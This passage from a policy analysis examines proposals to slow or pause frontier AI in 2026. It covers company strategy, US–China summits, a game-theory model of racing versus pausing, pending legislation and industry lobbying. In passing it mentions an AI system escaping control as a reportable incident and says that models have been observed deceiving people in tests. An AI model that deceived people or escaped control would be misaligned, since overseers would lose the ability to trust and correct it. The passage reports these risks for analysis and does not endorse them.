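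The deeper disagreement is about whether a careful company does more good by staying ahead. Amodei argues that rivals copy the leader's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the method works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company can improve its rivals' practices without leading, it has less excuse for racing to lead, and that the race also draws those rivals towards superintelligence. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate, so he sees little gain in others copying it.

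In late November this turned into a public argument over whether employees and companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies that Häggström counts on his own side. Much of the disagreement is about how governments would react. A leading company could achieve a great deal by stopping if that shocked governments into acting, but if they did nothing, the remaining companies would have one fewer careful competitor.

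### The charge of self-interest

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because testing and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its income than a small one, and a limit on progress tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Axios noted that in July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He presented these controls as a way to hold back powerful Chinese open-weight models, which also compete with Anthropic's products.

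The companies on the other side of the July argument also had interests at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Almost everyone in the industry holds a position that suits their interests, so that alone isn't a reason to dismiss an argument.

It is more useful to look for proposals that go against the company's interests. The November essay opposes any weakening of tort liability, the law under which people sue for harm, and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from such suits. It also says that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. A firm trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single national rule and immunity for anyone who follows it. However, "most areas" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's lobbyists could settle for less than its chief executive asks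 for.

The six-week postponement is better evidence of sincerity than any of the essays, because it gives rivals time to catch up. It is still not conclusive, since a company might have wanted those weeks for security work anyway, and a reputation for caution helps it to hire. Amodei's strategy depends on responsible behaviour being good for business, so outsiders will find it hard to tell principle from commercial advantage until the two conflict more sharply than they do over a six-week delay.

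## Are the governments that would have to act willing?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow frontier AI, and nearly all the leading developers work in one of those two countries. Their presidents have agreed to hold talks about the risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Leaders in Britain, France and the United Nations want more, but they have authority over far fewer frontier developers.

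### The United States

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported David Sacks's reaction a day after Amodei's first essay. Sacks, who used to run AI policy for President Trump, told the companies to slow down but stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline AI companies. His position would suit a company that slows down alone, but it would not help several companies slow down together, because they want the government to protect them from antitrust suits and to bind rivals that refuse to join.

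Trump went further on 22 September, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He also said that America led China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who opposes new global governance, told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

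Trump and Kratsios objected to global institutions and to stifling growth. A deal with China alone would need no global institution, but it would still stifle growth if it slowed AI development.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has done more than any other official to arrange talks with China, but he also believes strongly in the AI race against it. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

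The administration's actions are a little less consistent than its speeches. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, so it is willing to interrupt a leading company when it sees a security reason. It also tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If those limits are meant to hold back Chinese AI, the US government already supports a deliberate slowdown, but only for China.

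### China

Xi Jinping sounds more sympathetic. In September he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In November he called for cooperation on safety, while Trump again rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

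But these are not calls to slow down. A government can insist on human control and still build as fast as it can, and "misuse" mostly refers to what people do with a finished model. Chinese academic comment can be just as vague. A centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising", which could be true even if that cooperation never affects the pace of development.

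It is hard to tell what China would want if somebody offered it a real limit on frontier AI. A freeze on both sides would lock in the American lead, while a pause by American companies alone would let Chinese ones catch up. China also has a reason to keep releasing models, since it is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

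### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The September summit in Washington produced an agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight items, an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's version, in which the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

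Bessent described part of the plan in a speech on 10 November. The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) noted that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development.

After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the two leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). BigGo Finance adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent then announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and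 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding would restrict how the two armed forces use AI, but even strict compliance would not delay any training run.

The "joint guardrails" are a change of tone, perhaps a useful one, since in September Trump mainly talked about what he would not accept. The incident channel may matter more. If one government warned the other about an AI system that had escaped control, both would have the same evidence of danger at the same time, and officials who already knew each other could discuss what to do. But such channels do not reliably lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer, yet did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972.

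### Britain, France and the United Nations

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These measures would slow frontier AI only if a failed check obliged a developer to stop. The G20 includes both the United States and China, works by consensus, and issues declarations that are not legally binding.

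Britain could also act at home, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is reasonable if he fears driving research abroad, but it makes British action depend on the governments that are least willing to act.

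France has been the most active convener. It called the Security Council session in September, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the international community must regulate it. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call doesn't require signatories to slow down. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits.

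The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has come closest to asking for a slowdown. In September he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). The same week, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. On 23 November Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could limit the pace of AI development, but his appeal does not require it to. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

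### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

Governments could become more willing if their leaders came to see a slowdown as good for their own countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to show when a slowdown would be in a country's interest. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the mathematics is short enough for readers to check.

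Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. It gets 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the winner loses control, both states get −C, so C measures how bad that outcome is relative to how good winning is. A winner that paused never loses control, while a winner that raced loses it 15% of the time, a figure based on expert surveys.

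Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. With C = 1, racing alone is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57. The model's formula gives these payoffs to a state for three values of C:

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
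|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

With C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which most people have in mind when they call a moratorium unrealistic. With C = 3, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. With C = 10, it should pause regardless. In this example, the best choice changes at C of about 1.6 and again at about 8.9.

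The lower threshold is not very hard to meet, because anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put C well above 1.6. A smaller prize for winning, W, also makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

In this model, the state that is ahead should be more willing to pause, because it will probably win a careful race anyway. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning when both sides made the same choice, it should match a Chinese pause at almost any positive C, but China should match an American one only if C exceeded about 3.1. In public, however, Trump boasts of a large lead and rejects limits, while Xi asks for safeguards. Perhaps Trump gives the danger very little weight. ABC News noted that he continued to call fears about AI a "hoax", and someone who thinks the probability of disaster is near zero has no reason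 to care how large C is.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising. They cite expert warnings and polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. I think this is stronger evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public than of a lasting change among leaders. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

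A more technical problem is that the model gives a pausing state a chance of winning, as if it were still working carefully instead of stopping. If a moratorium stopped the work, a state that paused alone would have no chance. In the example above, racing against a racing rival would then be better than pausing by 0.425, however large C was, because the world would face the same 15% risk either way. A joint pause could still make sense, but there would no longer be a case for pausing regardless of what the rival did.

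### Distrust and the value of winning

The main objection to this argument is that neither government would believe the other had stopped. With C = 3 in the example, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. With C = 2, it needs to be about 79% sure. So the less worried a government is about the danger, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause.

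American officials do not have that confidence in China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The United States has also just tightened chip limits right before a friendly summit, so Chinese officials might suspect that a slowdown was another way to keep China behind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that being unable to verify compliance could prevent a moratorium even where self-interest favours one. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could detect better algorithms.

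Some people in both countries also think the prize for winning is enormous. If "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory, as Bessent put it, then W is close to 1. Roussel and colleagues cite a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence as a reason not to stop. The prize could be smaller than these people think, because the loser might copy the winner's system within months or share in the benefits. But leaders act on what they believe, and they also consider their own careers. A president with two years left in office may prefer a visible lead now to a lower risk of disaster under a successor.

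### What real willingness would look like

Speeches are weak evidence of willingness because a leader can give one and change nothing. A step that requires a government to give something up, or that is hard to reverse, would be better evidence.

A modest early sign of willingness from the United States and China would be a published list of the incidents that each must report through the new channel, with a deadline for each report. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the presidents have already agreed to prepare an "action plan" for the wider relationship. Such a list would fit easily into that plan. It would not slow AI, but it would show that the two governments can accept a specific duty.

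Spending on verification would be better evidence that a government is willing to limit frontier AI. Verification needs inspectors, secure measuring equipment and people who understand data centres, and a government that expected to sign a limit would start paying for them years ahead. Britain or France could do this without waiting for other countries, which could also use the results.

A signed text would matter a lot if it specified a verifiable quantity, such as a cap on compute or a minimum waiting period, and the date it took effect. A text that only affirmed human control would add little to what Xi and Burnham have already said. Either president could also make a conditional pledge, as the companies could, to impose a stated limit on domestic developers if the other did the same under inspection.

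The strongest sign that governments are willing to act would be giving foreign inspectors the right to enter the data centres where companies train frontier models. Governments resist such inspections because inspectors may learn secrets, so they rarely allow them unless they intend to keep the agreement. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections on its territory for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

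## What happens to bills that would pause or ban frontier AI?

No country has passed a law that pauses or bans frontier AI. Several legislatures have passed laws about frontier models, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans, test their models or report accidents. A company can comply and still train about as fast as it likes. Stricter bills have been vetoed, have lost their strictest clauses in negotiation or have stayed in committee.

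By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Many are unrelated to the pace of AI development. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, includes a bill about subpoenas for copyright owners and another about fraudulent advertisements. The table covers the main attempts to regulate frontier models.

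| Date | Measure and sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EU AI Act, European Commission | Require testing and incident reports; let the Commission restrict or recall a model | Law since August 2024 | Frontier duties apply since August 2025 |
| November 2023 | UK AI (Regulation) Bill, Lord Holmes | Create an AI authority | Passed the Lords, May 2024 | Lapsed at the 2024 election; Holmes reintroduced it in 2025 without government backing |
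| February 2024 | California SB 1047, Scott Wiener | Forbid release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Passed both chambers | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| January 2025 | California SB 53, Wiener | Require disclosure and incident reports | Law since September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| March 2025 | New York RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Require disclosure and incident reports | Governor signed it, December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
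| September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Require federal testing | Senate committee | Still there in June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Frontier framework bill, Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Require disclosure; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in the House | No floor vote by mid-September |
| 2026 | "Kill switch" bill, Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Let the government order a model shut down | House proposal | No floor vote by mid-September |
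| September 2026 | Senate draft, John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Let the government block a model's release | Negotiation | Stalled in late September |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI; ban superintelligence | Introduced | No vote |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Let the government block a model if a court sees imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated in Congress | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

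Only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop training across the industry. SB 1047, the kill-switch bill, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft could hold up a particular model if somebody found it dangerous, and the EU's law could do the same within Europe. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might delay a model while the Energy Department tests it. The other measures require disclosure or oversight, which takes staff time but does little to delay progress.

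Rules about release also don't address a large part of the problem, because a developer barred from releasing a model can still use it internally to build the next one. Automated AI research of this kind was the main concern of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### How strict bills turn into disclosure laws

California came closest to giving a state real power over frontier models. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train from any developer doing business in California, even one based elsewhere. Developers would have had to assess the risks before release and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

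In the month of his veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), took no position on any bill. It favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and accident reports, under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener then tied a new bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), to this work. As first introduced, the bill did little more than state that legislators intended to create safeguards, perhaps using the group's findings. The version Newsom signed nine months later gives the state no power to block a model.

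Something similar happened in New York. The legislature's RAISE Act had a clause that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal and signed a version modelled closely on California's law.

In both states, the legislature was willing to go further than the governor. Disclosure is an attractive compromise because it lets a governor act on AI safety without being blamed for driving an industry away. It may still help a later slowdown, since incident reports will give officials better evidence if they need to argue for one. Newsom has become more willing to regulate AI. In September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

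Europe has a stronger law, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. But that power covers only the European market, so it would not stop a training run in California. In Britain, Labour promised before the 2024 election to impose binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it has yet to introduce a bill.

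Federal proposals are mostly about testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as at least $1 million per day of violation. At that minimum, a year of violation would cost $365 million, which a company that spends billions on data centres could afford.

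The Senate draft goes further. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would make blocking harder by requiring the government to first show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That is a demanding test, since even experts dispute the timing of the danger. The leaked draft was also much weaker than the law Amodei asked for six weeks later, which included a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

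### The Sanders–Casar bill, step by step

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. It would work as follows:

1. **A permanent ban.** Nobody could build or deploy superintelligence. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, and also one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
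2. **A ban on "precursor characteristics".** These are abilities that the sponsors treat as warnings of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.
3. **A temporary pause.** Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
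4. **Approvals afterwards.** A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public release.

People who broke these rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty," as the sponsors call it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

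The definitions would cause trouble because a prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify as superintelligence. The sponsors' early summary set a lower bar than the one Stan describes, covering any system that could "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The precursor rule could also cover current models, because researchers have observed them deceiving people in tests. The new department might deal with this by supervising the removal of dangerous abilities, one of the tasks the summary gives it, but nobody yet knows how to remove deception reliably.

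The pause would also cover models well below the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The length of the pause is hard to predict. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years later. A Department of AI might take as long, and few agencies are "fully staffed". Senators who supported the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary, and a president who wanted to end it could rush out minimal rules.

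At its launch the bill had one sponsor in each chamber, and Roll Call named no other cosponsors. The Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, so even most of Casar's closest allies had not visibly signed on. ABC News reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

Some groups that share the sponsors' fears withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Casar acknowledged a related objection that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one, so anyone who thinks a slowdown must include China has a reason not to support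 the bill.

### How many legislators want a slowdown?

Congress has never held a recorded vote on pausing frontier AI, and few surveys have asked legislators about it. The best evidence is therefore what legislators have sponsored, signed or voted for, and most of it concerns measures weaker than a pause.

| Legislature | Evidence | Support | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill at launch | 1 independent, 1 Democrat, no Republicans | A pause and a ban |
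| US Senate | Vote of 1 July 2025 | 99 to 1 | Leaving states free to regulate AI |
| UK Parliament | Statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI, by December 2025 | More than 100 members, from several parties | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| European Parliament | Vote of March 2024 | 523 to 46 | The AI Act |

Support for a pause may extend beyond the bill's two sponsors, out of 535 members of Congress, since others may support one privately or prefer another bill. Ro Khanna, for instance, called that week for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which could lead to a slowdown without requiring one. The British signatories make up about 7% of both houses of Parliament, but a government could adopt the binding rules they want without slowing AI development.

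Republicans who worry about AI have mostly supported testing. Hawley wants to formalise evaluations he says the administration already does informally, and Moran wants the kill switch. Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger is a "hoax" but thought regulation should begin with the industry, as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

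### The fight over state laws

State bills can be blocked at fewer points than federal ones, and most of the leading American developers are based in California. A federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption) could therefore close the easiest legislative route to a slowdown.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year "moratorium" on state regulation of AI, not on AI itself. The Senate removed it by the 99–1 vote in the table. That November, Republicans tried at the last minute to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, as LawAI explained in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That attempt also failed.

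In 2026, supporters of preempting state AI laws began to offer safety rules in exchange. The Obernolte–Trahan version would preempt state laws for three years and also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". If Amodei is right that dangerous swarms of AI agents could arrive within a year, three years would be a long time to wait for further rules.

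The Senate draft would override state laws too, and so would parts of Anthropic's draft. Some states have planned for this. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill on safety protocols and transparency reports, would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

This exchange makes federal legislation harder to pass. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. A stricter standard might win her over but would probably lose Republican votes.

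### Five places where a bill can die

A Senate bill to slow frontier AI would first have to get through the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, has not managed to bring even the milder draft to a vote. He cancelled one session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. By late September he and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

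The next step is the Senate floor, where most bills need 60 votes and Thune, as majority leader, largely controls the schedule. He helped write the draft, which builds on the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), a bill that he and Klobuchar got through committee in the last Congress but that never became law. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, said in September that he did not see a solution ready for a vote.

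Passing a bill would be even harder in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson can keep it off the floor. On regulating AI, he has said, "We do not want to jump in." He told reporters that companies are free to slow down voluntarily, but "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its edge over China.

Fourth, the bill would go to the president. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he would presumably veto a pause. Finally, the law would have to survive in court. Judges can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and a 20-year sentence for building "superintelligence" would invite that challenge.

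A bill with a 50% chance of passing each of these five stages would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of passing them all, if the stages were independent. For a pause bill, 50% is far too high at present, because Johnson and Trump have both publicly opposed a pause.

But the stages are not independent. Republican leaders in Congress pay close attention to Trump, so if he decided that he wanted a slowdown, Cruz, Thune and Johnson would all become more likely to help. A disaster could change all their minds at once. The calculation below keeps the average chance at each stage at 50% but adds a 20% chance of a shock:

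| | Chance at each stage | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| A shock occurs (20% likely) | 90% | 59% |
| No shock occurs (80% likely) | 40% | 1% |
| Overall | 50% on average | 13% |

The overall chance is four times as high as before, and more than 90% of it comes from the case with a shock. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any bill that has almost no chance of passing in ordinary times. Such a bill's prospects depend mostly on how likely a shock is, and hardly at all on whether one more senator supports it in ordinary times.

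Congress has acted quickly after a shock before. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. A shock can also hurt a bill's chances at every stage. If a Chinese company suddenly took the lead in AI, a pause could lose supporters in both parties within days.

Sponsors can improve a bill's chances by weakening it, as the governors of California and New York showed. Congress is therefore considerably more likely to pass some law on frontier AI than one that slows development. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only measure that looked possible before the election was a relatively weak one on electricity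 costs.

The federal bills in the table lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The drafts may still help Congress act quickly after a crisis. Congress could pass the Patriot Act so fast after the September 11 attacks partly because officials had wanted several of its powers for years.

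## Who opposes a slowdown, and how strong are they?

The firmest opponents of a slowdown are chip makers, AI investors, developers of open models, and officials who put competition with China first. They have an advantage because the American system lets them stop a bill at any of several stages. But the AI industry split in 2026, and several companies with much to lose asked for a slower pace.

### What each group stands to lose

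Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer, and larger training runs need more of them. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, came out against a slowdown two days before Amodei's first essay. In June 2025 Huang had already accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and said that safe development happens in the open. He has also argued that talk of doom scares off investment that would make AI safer. US export controls have already cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

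Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google have filled data centres with these chips, expecting models to keep improving. Their executives often point out that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. That is a good argument against switching AI off, but existing models could keep running during a pause in training. This may be partly why Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined those who backed pacing, as Parekh reports.

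Some investors say that delaying AI kills people. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people would die whom AI could have saved. If better AI would eventually save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000, since roughly 8 billion people are alive. So the argument depends mostly on whether delay makes AI any safer. Andreessen has dismissed the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, so in his view delay has almost no benefit. Others make a similar argument about the economy. Because growth compounds, losing a year of it would leave people a little poorer in every later year.

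Start-ups worry about the legal cost of following many different state laws. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have used this "patchwork" argument against state regulation. The argument is weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which hardly any start-up can afford.

Developers of open models warn that if only a few licensed companies may build the most powerful AI, those companies and the governments that license them will gain power over everyone else. Some conservatives share this worry. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them. Supporters of a slowdown have no easy answer to the worry about concentrated power, because a limit is easier to enforce when there are fewer developers.

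Officials and commentators who prioritize competition with China argue that a slowdown would throw away America's lead. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) makes this case. It also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who says that a developer already faces huge legal claims if its product enables a damaging cyberattack, so trading some power for reliability is good business. If he is right, the market will slow companies as much as needed, but liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster whose damages would exceed what a company could pay.

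### Why a few losers usually beat many winners

Nvidia illustrates Mancur Olson's point that people with a lot at stake organise more readily than people with a little. The company raised its annual lobbying budget to $4.9 million while export controls were costing it the estimated $50 billion in sales. Counting revenue alone, the budget pays for itself if it raises the chance of recovering those sales by 0.01 percentage points. A citizen may care just as much about slowing AI, but one more letter to a senator almost never changes the result, and people who write no letters get the same protection, so most people leave the work to others.

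Nvidia's lobbying may well have worked. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the company sell a powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. But his administration tightened the chip limits again in November 2026, so even Nvidia does not always get the policy it wants.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson described how the public sometimes defeats an industry when a skilled campaigner uses a scandal or crisis to make legislators afraid of siding with it, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s. In 2026, campaigners for AI safety also had the advantage of a rich ally inside the AI industry.

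### Did lobbying follow the public appeals?

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up what 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent on lobbying about all subjects in the first half of 2026, and arrives at $41.8 million. It also gives figures for single companies:

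| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

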